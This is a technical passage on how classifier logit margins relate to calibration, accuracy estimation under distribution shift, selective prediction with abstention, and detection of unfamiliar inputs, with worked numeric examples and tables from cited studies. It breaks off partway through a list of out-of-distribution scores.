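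Normalising by the length of the weights would separate these two classifiers, but it would favour the wrong one. An engineer needs other evidence to tell whether the feature behind a margin will remain valid, such as examples in which the suspected shortcut and the label disagree. The same is true of classifiers that screen for unsafe text. Even a few such examples can help in choosing a model. On CelebA, using group labels to choose the settings raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 57.5% to 72.8%, though it made almost no difference on the other two data sets.

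## Can margins estimate accuracy after the data change?

Margins often give a useful estimate of a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data, but they can't guarantee one. Most methods measure how often predictions with a given margin are right on data like the training data, then apply the result to the new batch. The estimate is too high if predictions with the same margin are right less often on the new data, as happens when a model relies on a shortcut that has stopped working. Engineers can improve the estimate if they know what kind of shift has occurred, but they can't determine this from the margins.

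### From a margin to a probability

For two classes, softmax simplifies to a logistic function of the logit margin m. With temperature T,

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T)).

With two classes, a margin of 3 gives 95% confidence at a temperature of 1 and 82% at a temperature of 2. Raising the temperature moves every confidence towards 50% without changing any decision. With more than two classes, confidence in the chosen class also depends on the lower logits, but raising the temperature still reduces it without changing the decision.

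Engineers choose T with held-out data, which are labelled examples from the same source as the training data that the network didn't train on. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, gives the usual rule, which is to minimise

−(1/n) Σ ln p_T(y_i | x_i),

where p_T(y_i | x_i) is the probability of example i's correct class after dividing the logits by T. For two classes, setting the derivative to zero shows what this achieves. The best T satisfies

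Σ m_i · (c_i − confidence_i) = 0,

where m_i is the margin of prediction i, and c_i is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence then matches accuracy on average over the held-out data, with larger margins counting for more.

Suppose every held-out prediction has a margin of 3 and 82% of them are right. The fitted temperature is then about 2. If the data change so that only 60% of predictions with this margin are right, the network's confidence stays at 82%. A temperature of about 7.4 would correct the confidence, but finding that value would require labels for the new data.

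Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, can remove most of the calibration error on familiar data. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), it cut the expected calibration error of a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 4.16% to 1.14%. But the result depends on the held-out labels used to fit the temperature. Dogah compared temperatures fitted on one label per example with temperatures fitted on the full range of human annotators' answers. Matching the annotators required a temperature about 1.3 times as high for photographs, and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for pairs of sentences whose logical relation people often dispute. A network that looks calibrated against majority labels can therefore be overconfident where people disagree.

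### Calibration after a shift

In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested many ways of estimating uncertainty on shifted data. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), they found that calibration applied after training fell short, while ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, stayed calibrated. Later measurements confirm that temperature scaling, one such calibration method, falls short, but their results for ensembles are more mixed.

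In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image networks on four collections of satellite and aerial images. They trained only a new last layer for each task and fitted its temperature on 400 clean images. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. At the middle level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and almost every network became overconfident.

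Temperature scaling did not reduce ECE under this cloud. ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. On clean images, ECE had averaged below 0.04, which gave little sign that any correction was necessary. ECE on clean images was also no help in choosing a network, because the ranking it produced had a Kendall correlation of only 0.07 with the ranking under cloud.

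Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on satellite images did worse because their features changed less when the images deteriorated. If clouds barely change the features, they barely change the logits, so confidence stays high while accuracy falls. But the evidence is correlational, and one network with similarly steady features was the least overconfident of all.

Results are somewhat better for real changes of hospital, camera and place. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms, retinal scans and wildlife photographs. For single models, the best approach was to add some unrelated images to the held-out data before fitting the temperature. They used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the held-out images, and these helped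 even with medical scans. This is probably because no class is the right answer for a texture, so including textures raises the fitted temperature and lowers confidence on all images. That would also explain why calibration on familiar data often got worse.

In the same study, ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models, especially when the researchers fitted each model's temperature before averaging. Adding textures often made the ensembles worse. Lehmann and colleagues saw smaller gains from their ensembles, and for one network the ensemble increased ECE at the highest level of cloud. Each of their ensembles had five last layers on top of the same features, so the members probably made many of the same mistakes. They also tried a Gaussian process as the last layer, which averages over many plausible functions. It roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled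 it on clean images.

These remedies mostly lower confidence in general, which helps if accuracy falls but otherwise hurts. The difficulty extends beyond images. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) reports that calibration methods designed for networks that classify linked items, such as papers that cite each other, fail in the same way as temperature scaling once the data change.

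### Correcting for changed class frequencies

One kind of shift has an exact correction. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class k for a given input is proportional to the frequency of class k multiplied by the probability that a member of class k looks like this input. Let p_k be the class's share of the training data and q_k its share of the new data. If members of each class look the same as before, only the frequency has changed. We can therefore multiply each old probability by q_k/p_k and rescale the results to sum to 1. This is the same as adding ln(q_k/p_k) to each logit after dividing by the temperature. The margin of the leading class a over the runner-up b becomes

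m/T + ln(q_a/p_a) − ln(q_b/p_b).

Suppose the two classes were equally common in training and the runner-up is now nine times as common as the leader. The margin falls by ln 9, or about 2.20. At a temperature of 1, a margin of 2 becomes −0.20, so the decision reverses, and 88% confidence in the old leader becomes 55% confidence in the other class. At a temperature of 2, calibration first halves the margin to 1, and the correction then lowers it to −1.20. In this second case, an engineer who corrects the raw logits without first calibrating them will leave some decisions unchanged that should reverse.

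The correction is valid if each class looks the same as before, the probabilities were calibrated on data with the training frequencies, and the training data included every class. The engineer must also know the new frequencies or estimate them. Here is how the estimate works with a program that flags spotted leaves as diseased. Suppose 90% of diseased leaves and 30% of healthy ones have spots, and the two kinds were equally common in training, so the program was right on 80% of leaves. In a new batch it flags 84%. If a share q of the new leaves is diseased, then

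0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.84,

so q = 0.9. Diseased leaves are now nine times as common as healthy ones.

In the training data, an unspotted leaf was healthy with probability 0.875, which is a margin of 1.95. The correction of 2.20 exceeds this margin and reverses the decision, so the corrected program flags every leaf. Its accuracy on the new batch is 90%, compared with 88% without the correction, but it no longer identifies any healthy leaves. The correction maximises overall accuracy, which may not be what a farmer wants.

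The correction does harm if the assumption is false. Suppose spots became more common for some other reason, and a spotted leaf is still diseased with probability 0.75 and an unspotted one with probability 0.125. The original program would be right on 77% of the new leaves, but flagging every leaf would be right on only 65%. This is covariate shift. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that covariate shift requires a different procedure, which gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new inputs. That procedure works only if the old data include examples of every kind of input in the new data.

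### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Often an engineer only wants to know what share of a new batch the model gets right. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard methods for estimating this. The simplest is average confidence, which equals accuracy in expectation if the model is calibrated on the new data. Difference of confidences allows for a constant calibration error by subtracting the fall in average confidence from the accuracy on held-out data. Suppose a model is right on 92% of held-out images with an average confidence of 96%, and its average confidence on a new batch is 88%. Average confidence estimates the new accuracy at 88%, while difference of confidences estimates it at 92 − (96 − 88) = 84%.

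In 2022, Saurabh Garg and colleagues proposed using a confidence threshold to estimate accuracy on new data. They set the threshold so that the share of held-out examples below it equals the held-out error rate. If that error rate is 8%, then 8% of the held-out examples fall below the threshold. If 23% of the new inputs fall below the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 77%. With two classes, a threshold on the logit margin would give the same estimate, because confidence always rises with the margin. In that case, changing the temperature doesn't affect the estimate either.

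The examples below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong. The method's error is

estimated accuracy − true accuracy = (share wrong but above the threshold) − (share right but below it).

The threshold is set so that, on the held-out data, the share of inputs that are confident mistakes equals the share that are correct answers below the threshold. The estimate is right on the new data only if these two shares stay equal. If the estimate is 77%, but 10% of the new inputs are confident mistakes and 4% are correct answers below the threshold, the true accuracy is 71%. When a shortcut fails, the model makes many confident mistakes, so the method will overestimate accuracy.

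In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out that the threshold also has to be reset for every new model. They propose training one estimator on many models and shifts, so that it can adapt quickly to a model it wasn't trained on.

### Scores that use the logits

Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, start from the link between logits and distances in feature space. They assume that good decision boundaries run through regions with few inputs. If so, most inputs lie far from a boundary, and the few close to one are the likely mistakes. If a boundary instead runs through a region with many inputs, distance from it is a weak indicator of whether a prediction is right.

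Their method, MaNo, turns each input's logits into K positive shares that sum to 1, where K is the number of classes. For N inputs with shares s_ik, the score is

( (1/NK) · Σ_i Σ_k s_ik⁴ )^(1/4).

Raising the shares to the fourth power gives the largest shares the most weight. For a single input and three classes, the score is 0.33 if the shares are equal and 0.76 if one class has the entire share. The photograph with probabilities of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02 for cat, fox and toad scores 0.61.

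The shares are usually the softmax probabilities. But the exponentials in softmax magnify errors in the logits, so MaNo replaces exp(z) with 1 + z + z²/2 when the model's predictions on the batch are uncertain overall. It then subtracts the lowest resulting value from all the values. The photograph's logits of 4, 2.5 and 0.5 then give shares of 0.69, 0.31 and 0. When some logits are negative, this formula can give different logits the same value. For example, −4 and 2 both give 5. The switch also depends on the model's confidence rather than its calibration, so a model that is confidently wrong keeps the exponentials.

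Xie and colleagues measured how closely each score followed a straight line when plotted against true accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average R² was 0.92 for average confidence, 0.93 for thresholding and 0.996 for MaNo. The gap was wider on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. There, R² was 0.44 for average confidence, 0.49 for thresholding and 0.89 for MaNo. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024), by the same group, estimates accuracy from how much one training step on the new data would change the last layer. This method also assumes that most mistakes have low confidence.

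Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, learn which regions of logit space contain mistakes. They noticed that one confidence threshold doesn't suit every class. In a bird classifier, for example, mistakes persisted at higher confidence in one class than in the other. ALSA places reference points, called anchors, among the logits. Each anchor j has a strength a_j, which may be negative, and a number v_j that controls how quickly its influence fades. The estimated probability that a prediction is right is the logistic function of

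Σ_j a_j · exp(−v_j² d_j²),

where d_j is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the input's logits and the anchor. The researchers fit all the anchors on held-out data, where they know which predictions are right, and average the probabilities over the new batch. An input far from every anchor gets a probability of 1/K, the same as guessing. Because only the angle matters, doubling every logit doesn't change the estimate. This avoids the problem of scale, but it also means that ALSA ignores the absolute size of the margin.

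The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points.

| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholding | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 with artificial corruptions | 9.5 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| ImageNetV2, newly collected photographs | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Amazon reviews, different subpopulation | 3.7 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
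| Handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds | 13.3 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |
| Office-31, the same objects in different settings | 38.7 | 34.5 | 41.6 | 7.8 |
| Research papers from later years | 9.1 | 3.7 | 25.3 | 1.3 |

Thresholding was the most accurate of these methods on ImageNetV2 and the corrupted images, but it was off by more than 40 points on Office-31. ALSA's largest error in the table is much smaller, at 7.8 points, but an error of that size could still hide a serious fall in accuracy. ALSA also had trouble following changes in accuracy for one of the four networks that classified research papers. Its yearly estimates for that network had a correlation of only 0.46 with the true accuracy, compared with 0.85 for average confidence, although the average confidence estimates were about 30 points off.

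### The spread of predictions across classes

After a shift, a model may assign most inputs to a few classes. Average confidence doesn't measure this. Suppose a model labels every image in a batch "cat" with 90% confidence, but half the images show dogs. The accuracy estimated from average confidence is 90%, but the true accuracy is 50%.

Confidence optimal transport, which Yuzhe Lu and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the class frequencies in the original data to correct this. It assigns each input to a class so that the overall frequencies match the original ones, and scores the input 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for that class. The estimated error is the lowest average score that any such assignment can achieve. Suppose the model gives every image in a batch a 0.9 probability of being a cat, and cats and dogs were equally common in the original data. Half the images must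 be assigned to "dog", scoring 0.9 each, and the others to "cat", scoring 0.1 each. The average is 0.5, which is the true error if half the images are dogs. If they are all cats, the estimate is still 0.5, although every answer is right.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, this method reduced the error on Office-31 to 11.4 points but raised it to 9.6 points on ImageNetV2. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) used a similar transport method with the training frequencies. Most of the method's errors were below 10 points, and changes in the mix of predicted classes affected them less than they affected the errors of average confidence.

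Deng and colleagues recommend the nuclear norm, which measures both how confident the predictions are and how evenly they are spread across classes. They put the predicted probabilities into a matrix with one row per input and one column per class, add up the matrix's singular values and divide by the largest possible total. With two classes, the score is 0.5 if every prediction is evenly split and 0.71 if the model assigns every input to the same class with probability 1. The score reaches 1 only if the model assigns half the inputs to each class, all with probability 1.

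The study tested 12 scores on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and photographs of 200 bird species, and on many artificially corrupted versions of each. The table gives the R² between each score and true accuracy for a fixed model across many versions of the data. The last column gives the worst result among 16 combinations of model and data.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | Birds | ImageNet, image corruptions | ImageNet, 3D corruptions | Worst case |
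|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Thresholding | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| MaNo | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Optimal transport | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

MaNo performed worst with ConvNeXt, a newer type of network, on corrupted ImageNet images. Xie and colleagues reported an average R² of 0.99 on the same kind of data with older residual networks, so success with one type of network doesn't guarantee success with another.

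An engineer also can't get an accuracy figure from a high R² alone. To convert a score into a percentage, they have to fit a line using shifted data with known labels. Deng and colleagues fitted theirs on artificially corrupted images, and real shifted data sets fell close to the line for the nuclear norm. This is encouraging, but they tested only a few real data sets.

These tests mostly used balanced classes, which favour scores that reward an even spread across classes. When the researchers made some ImageNet classes much rarer than others, scores based only on spread did badly. The nuclear norm and optimal transport became less reliable once the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one. Average confidence and difference of confidences stayed closely related to accuracy throughout.

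### Why no method can always work

Suppose two batches contain the same inputs but have different correct labels. A method that uses only the inputs and the model must give the same accuracy estimate for both. If the model is right on 90% of one batch and 50% of the other, the estimate is wrong by at least 20 percentage points for at least one batch. If the accuracies are 100% and 0%, the error is at least 50 points. Adding random choices to the method can't help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies this argument to methods that output a set of possible classes, and notes that more unlabelled data can't help either.

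An estimate can therefore be reliable only if some assumption links the old labels to the new ones. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that, in general, nobody can measure how compatible the two sets of labels are without labels from the new data. In the leaf example, the program's accuracy is 88% if disease has become more common and 77% if spots have become more common for another reason. The program flags 84% of the new leaves and has an average confidence of 77% in both cases, so the accuracy estimate depends on which case we assume.

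Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) showed the same problem in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, using a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It can also fall because a database error replaces some activity counts with zero, which doesn't change what users do. They simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1-score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines what share of cancellations the model catches with what share of its warnings are right.

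Giving more weight to old users who resembled the new ones had an average error of 0.01 when behaviour had changed and 0.16 after the database fault. A transport method that carried old labels over to altered records had an error of 0.05 after the fault and 0.41 when behaviour had changed. When both changes happened together, the weighting method had an error of 0.11 and the transport method 0.36, while assuming that the score hadn't changed gave an error of 0.06.

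Labeling a small random sample of the new data gives a direct estimate of accuracy. If an engineer labels 100 randomly chosen inputs and the model is right on 77 of them, its true accuracy is probably within about 8 points of 77%, whatever kind of shift has occurred. With 400 labels, the range narrows to about 4 points. That is little work to avoid an error as large as the 40 points on Office-31, but it isn't possible when the right answer takes months to emerge, as with loan defaults.

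### Compared with ordinary test accuracy

Ordinary test accuracy is the baseline for all these methods. It is a poor baseline for a single model used on many different batches, because it predicts the same accuracy for every batch, while a score computed on each batch can track changes in accuracy.

Ordinary accuracy is a much harder predictor to beat when comparing many models on one shifted batch. Miller and colleagues found that accuracy under shift often follows a straight line when plotted against ordinary accuracy across models. Fitting that line usually requires labelled shifted data for at least some of the models. In 2022 Christina Baek and colleagues found that when accuracies follow a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree with each other tend to follow the same line. Agreement can be measured without labels, so it can be used to estimate the line when labelled shifted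 data are unavailable.

Deng and colleagues also ranked models by each of their 12 scores, which did not include held-out accuracy. On ImageNetV2, the Spearman correlation with true accuracy was 0.71 for average confidence and 0.99 for difference of confidences. The second score equals the first plus the model's held-out accuracy minus its held-out confidence, so much of its success probably comes from held-out accuracy rather than from the model's confidence on the new images.

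Label-free scores are more useful where accuracy on the original data doesn't predict accuracy on the new data. Under heavy sensor noise, for example, clean accuracy barely predicted how Lehmann and colleagues' networks ranked on the noisy images (Kendall correlation 0.05). Miller and colleagues had found a similar weakness with tumour images from a new hospital. The methods that rely on held-out accuracy also failed on those images, where thresholding had a Spearman correlation of 0.11 with true accuracy and difference of confidences 0.05, while the nuclear norm reached 0.77. That data set has two equally common classes, which suits the nuclear norm. On photographs from wildlife cameras, where some species are far more common than others, average confidence ranked the models slightly better than the nuclear norm did (0.91 against 0.88), and a score based only on spread tended to rank them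 in the wrong order (−0.42).

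## Can margins pick out the predictions that will be wrong?

Margins pick out errors well on data similar to the training data, where wrong predictions usually have smaller margins than correct ones. Scores that take more computation rarely find errors better. Margins become less effective at separating wrong predictions from correct ones when the data change, and in groups on which the model is mostly wrong, the wrong predictions can have the larger margins. Margins are also less dependable for the separate task of recognising inputs that belong to no known class.

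### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a model gives a prediction only when a score such as confidence or the logit margin reaches a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, and the input may go to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs that get a prediction, and selective risk is the share of those predictions that are wrong. An engineer usually chooses the threshold using a small labelled sample to reach a target coverage or risk.

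The table applies this to the nine toy predictions that illustrated AUROC earlier, of which six are correct and three are wrong.

| Answer if confidence is at least | Answers | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 | 100% | 33% |
| 0.55 | 8 | 2 | 89% | 25% |
| 0.64 | 6 | 1 | 67% | 17% |
| 0.80 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 11% | 100% |

A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold. With a good score, risk keeps falling as coverage falls. Here it falls to 17% and then rises, because the most confident prediction is wrong. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average risk over all coverages, so lower is better. For these nine predictions the average is 37%, which is worse than the 33% a random order would give, although the AUROC of 0.61 is better than chance. The area is worse because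 a confident error stays among the accepted answers at almost every threshold and raises the risk each time.

### Good rankings and good probabilities

The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence would damage calibration but leave the curve unchanged. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, saw this with a network that labels each pixel of a retinal photograph as blood vessel or background. For one way of running the network, temperature scaling raised the ECE from 0.035 to 0.043 but left the AUROC for finding wrong pixels at 0.722.

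A score can also be better calibrated but worse at separating wrong predictions from correct ones. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained one network on CIFAR-10 and fitted a small model to estimate the chance that each prediction was wrong. The first version used confidence and entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. The second added the distance between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class. This lowered the ECE of the error estimates from 0.026 to 0.019, a difference small enough to be noise, but cut the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881.

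Although a change of temperature can't alter the order of the confidences with two classes, it can with more, as Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) point out in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*. For example, the photograph with logits of 4, 2.5 and 0.5 has a confidence of 0.80, and another with logits of 4, 2 and 2 has a confidence of 0.79. Doubling all the logits raises the confidences to 0.95 and 0.96, so the second photograph now ranks higher. Its logit margin is larger both before the doubling (2 against 1.5) and after it (4 against 3). As the logits grow, the order of the confidences approaches the order of the logit margins.

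### Geometric margins

The three researchers therefore propose ranking predictions by margins computed from the raw logits. One of their two scores is the ordinary logit margin. The other, the geometric margin, first divides each class's logit by the length of that class's weight vector,

d_k = z_k / ‖w_k‖,

and then subtracts the second-highest d from the highest. Each d_k is the signed distance, in feature space, from the input to the surface where class k's logit is zero. The result differs from the distance to the decision boundary, and the class with the highest d need not be the predicted one. If the cat logit is 4 with a weight vector of length 2, and the fox logit is 2.5 with a weight vector of length 1, fox leads by 2.5 to 2 although the network answers "cat".

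A toy problem with four overlapping round clusters shows how the scores differ. Rejecting the 20% of points with the smallest geometric margin removes those near the boundaries between classes, while rejecting the 20% with the lowest confidence mostly removes those near the centre, where all four classes meet. The geometric margin gave the lower risk, even after small random shifts of the points, but after large shifts it lost its advantage at high coverage. The comparison is somewhat unfair to confidence, because dividing the logits by 0.15 would make the softmax probabilities exactly right in this problem, and no score can rank errors better than the true probabilities do.

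The table gives average selective risk for real networks. The first two columns include only coverages up to 10%, where a cautious system would operate. The mixed ImageNet data combine ordinary photographs, corrupted photographs, and photographs of classes absent from training. Every answer on this last group counts as wrong. The wildlife photographs come from both familiar and new places, and the product reviews come from both familiar and new reviewers.

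| Score | ImageNet, up to 10% | Mixed ImageNet, up to 10% | Mixed ImageNet, all coverages | Wildlife, all coverages | Reviews, all coverages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 0.2% | 0.3% | 5.4% | 10.0% | 14.2% |
| Geometric margin | 0.3% | 0.5% | 5.4% | 10.0% | 14.6% |
| Confidence | 3.2% | 5.2% | 6.6% | 10.1% | 14.0% |

On ImageNet, the margins are far better than confidence at identifying errors among the most trusted answers. Most of that advantage also appears on ordinary photographs, so it comes more from this network's softmax probabilities than from the shift. On the wildlife photographs and the reviews, the margins are about as good as confidence. The geometric margin did no better than the plain logit margin, which can be computed without the network's weights.

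### Do more expensive checks find more errors?

Kalita and Singh tested whether checking a prediction under their six mild edits reveals errors that confidence does not. They ran 201 evaluations on five groups of models. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions on unaltered images. The consistency score is the one they used to detect attacks.

| Models | Evaluations | Confidence | Logit margin | Consistency score |
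|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, only the last layer trained on the task | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 |
| Transformers, only the last layer trained on the task | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen varied models | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 |
| Ensembles of last layers | 36 | 0.851 | Not reported | 0.786 |

The consistency score performed worse in every group. For the first group, it was worse by 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073) and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute as confidence. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, the share of edits that left the decision unchanged scored 0.508 at finding errors, no better than chance, while the logit margin scored 0.773.

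The flip inequality helps explain this. Whether an edit changes a decision depends on the margin, which the original output already contains, and on how far the edit moves the logits. A check can therefore help only if edits move the logits of wrong predictions differently from those of correct predictions with the same logits. To test this, Kalita and Singh sorted each run's images into ten groups by margin and measured how well the size of the movement separated right from wrong predictions within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, so the movement carried almost no information about which predictions were wrong.

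Averaging a network's predictions over altered copies of an image works better than checking whether those predictions disagree. For the fully trained networks, the confidence of the average over flipped and slightly shifted copies reached 0.939, compared with 0.920 for a single copy. Averaging can improve the probability estimates.

Distance in feature space did not help Gogulapati find errors either. The network was wrong on 708 of 10,000 test images. The table shows how many of these errors remain among the most trusted predictions.

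| Predictions accepted | Ranked by confidence | Ranked by confidence, entropy and distance | Ranked by distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 34 | 48 |
| 7,000 | 43 | 111 | 157 |
| 8,000 | 98 | 171 | 269 |
| 9,000 | 283 | 286 | 461 |

Adding distance did the most harm among the most trusted predictions, where an error matters most. It also made a low error rate harder to guarantee. Gogulapati set a target of at most 5% errors and computed an upper bound on each candidate threshold's true error rate, adjusted for comparing 315 rules. On 1,000 labelled images, the best confidence rule accepted 845 predictions, of which 15 were wrong (1.8%). Its upper bound was 4.0%, so it qualified. With only 250 labelled images, a confidence rule still qualified and covered 71% of the test set, but no rule that used distance qualified.

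These results come from a single training run and use a simple measure of distance. ShiftGuard includes no tests on shifted data, and its guarantee holds only for images from the same source as the labelled ones.

### Finding errors after the data change

Kalita and Singh did test shifted data, using CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption. Across all 19, the consistency score again did slightly worse than confidence (0.828 against 0.835). Under the four kinds of noise, however, it beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11. A score based on blurring alone reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a decision that changes after blurring probably depended on that noise.

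Noise was also the shift that made the networks most overconfident, with average confidence 38 points above accuracy. Across the 19 corruptions, the more overconfident the networks were, the more the checks added to confidence (Spearman correlation 0.88). To use both sources of information, the researchers fitted a model that combined them. On noisy images its AUROC gain over confidence features alone depended on which labelled images it had learned from:

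- 0.13 with images that had the same kind of noise
- 0.067 when the training images included other kinds of noise
- 0.009 with unaltered images only
- 0.002 with all the corruptions other than noise

The gain didn't carry over to an unseen family of shifts. On blurred images, a model fitted to the other families did 0.046 worse than confidence features alone. An engineer can use a blur check when a camera is known to have become noisy, but has little reason to expect a benefit when the change is unknown.

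Maganti's vessel-labelling network became much less accurate on corrupted images, but its uncertainty score still helped find the wrong pixels. The study measures quality by the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted and true vessels coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. Strong noise, blur and a fourfold loss of resolution cut the Dice score from 0.764 to 0.186 and the AUROC for finding wrong pixels from 0.765 to 0.655, so the uncertainty score kept a little over half of its advantage over chance. Milder corruption lowered the AUROC about as much, to 0.648, although the Dice score only fell to 0.517. On photographs from two other collections, the Dice score fell by about 0.065, but the AUROC barely changed (0.846 and 0.835, compared with 0.850 on the original collection).

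The study's deferral rule directly uses the margin between the two class probabilities, 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the probability of a vessel. It multiplies the uncertainty u, which measures how much repeated predictions disagree, by 1 minus this margin. Two pixels with u = 0.05 and vessel probabilities of 0.52 and 0.92 score 0.048 and 0.008, so the first goes to a person sooner. When u came from runs with parts of the network randomly switched off, this rule lowered the error rate by 49% after deferring 11% of pixels. A fixed threshold on u alone deferred 33% and lowered the error rate by 26%. When u came from rotated and flipped copies of the image, including the margin made almost no difference. Neither version can catch a thin vessel that the network labels as background with high probability in every repeated prediction.

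The networks made many errors of this stable kind on Kalita and Singh's retinal scans. On drusen scans, which were rare in training, their wrong answers were as steady under mild edits as their other answers. The AUROC for finding errors was 0.778 for confidence and 0.693 for the consistency score, well below the figures for ordinary photographs. A network trained from scratch on retinal scans still had the problem. It was right on 75% of the test scans but kept its decision in 95% of trials.

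The change in class frequencies was part of the cause. Correcting the logits for the new frequencies raised the share of drusen cases the models recognised from 14% to 53%, and closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency. The researchers then reproduced the effect with photographs by removing 98% of the training images of birds and cats. The network recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but its decisions on them stayed the same in 82% of trials.

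### Abstaining can widen gaps between groups

A threshold that lowers the average error rate can raise it for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied five data sets with known shortcuts, again grouping the examples by label and shortcut. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more often. On CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell. On three others, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On the fifth, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the model answered only half the questions, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

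One of the data sets contains chest X-rays, and the task is to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then tends to miss patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to need a diagnosis.

To explain the results, Jones and colleagues gave each prediction a signed margin M, which is its confidence score if it is right and minus that score if it is wrong. For two classes their score is half the logit margin, so M is half the labelled margin. At threshold τ, the accuracy among the answered inputs is

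P(M ≥ τ) / (P(M ≥ τ) + P(M ≤ −τ)).

Suppose a group's signed margins are distributed symmetrically about a centre, and the logarithm of their cumulative distribution function is concave to the left of that centre. This second property is called left-log-concavity, and the normal distribution has it. Under these conditions, if the group's accuracy without abstention is at least 50%, raising the abstention threshold provably never lowers accuracy on the remaining predictions. If the accuracy without abstention is 50% or less, raising the threshold never improves it.

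Suppose the distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation 1. A prediction with score c is then e^(2μc) times as likely to be right as wrong. When μ is negative, this ratio shrinks as c grows, so the most confident predictions are the least reliable. The table shows three cases.

| Centre of the group's margins | Accuracy, answering everything | Accuracy at threshold 1 | Coverage at threshold 1 |
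|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Real margin distributions are not exactly symmetric, so the theorem doesn't account for groups whose accuracy first rises and then falls. But it does show that abstaining on small margins can lower overall accuracy if distribution shift makes a group like the one in the last row common.

The researchers compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chose them at random without regard to group. The real classifiers did worse on the worst group, so selecting answers by confidence favoured the groups that already did well. As a remedy, the researchers tested group DRO, which trains a network to do well on its worst group. It made accuracies similar across groups before any abstention, and abstaining then helped every group. Group DRO requires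 group labels for the training data, which engineers often lack.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection, which identifies inputs of a kind absent from training, is a different task from error detection, which identifies wrong answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show unknown classes and a model is right on 80% of the other 900. A perfect detector of unknown classes would remove the 100, but 180 of the remaining 900 answers would still be wrong. A detector that also flags familiar objects in unfamiliar settings may discard correct answers.

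The size of the margin is an unreliable sign of whether an input is unfamiliar. A small margin may come from a familiar but ambiguous image, such as a blurred animal that could be a cat or a fox. Confidence can also rise far from the training data, so an unfamiliar image may have a large margin. Researchers have designed scores that use the logits in other ways. For each of the three scores below, a low value suggests an unfamiliar input.

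- The maximum-logit score is simply the highest logit.
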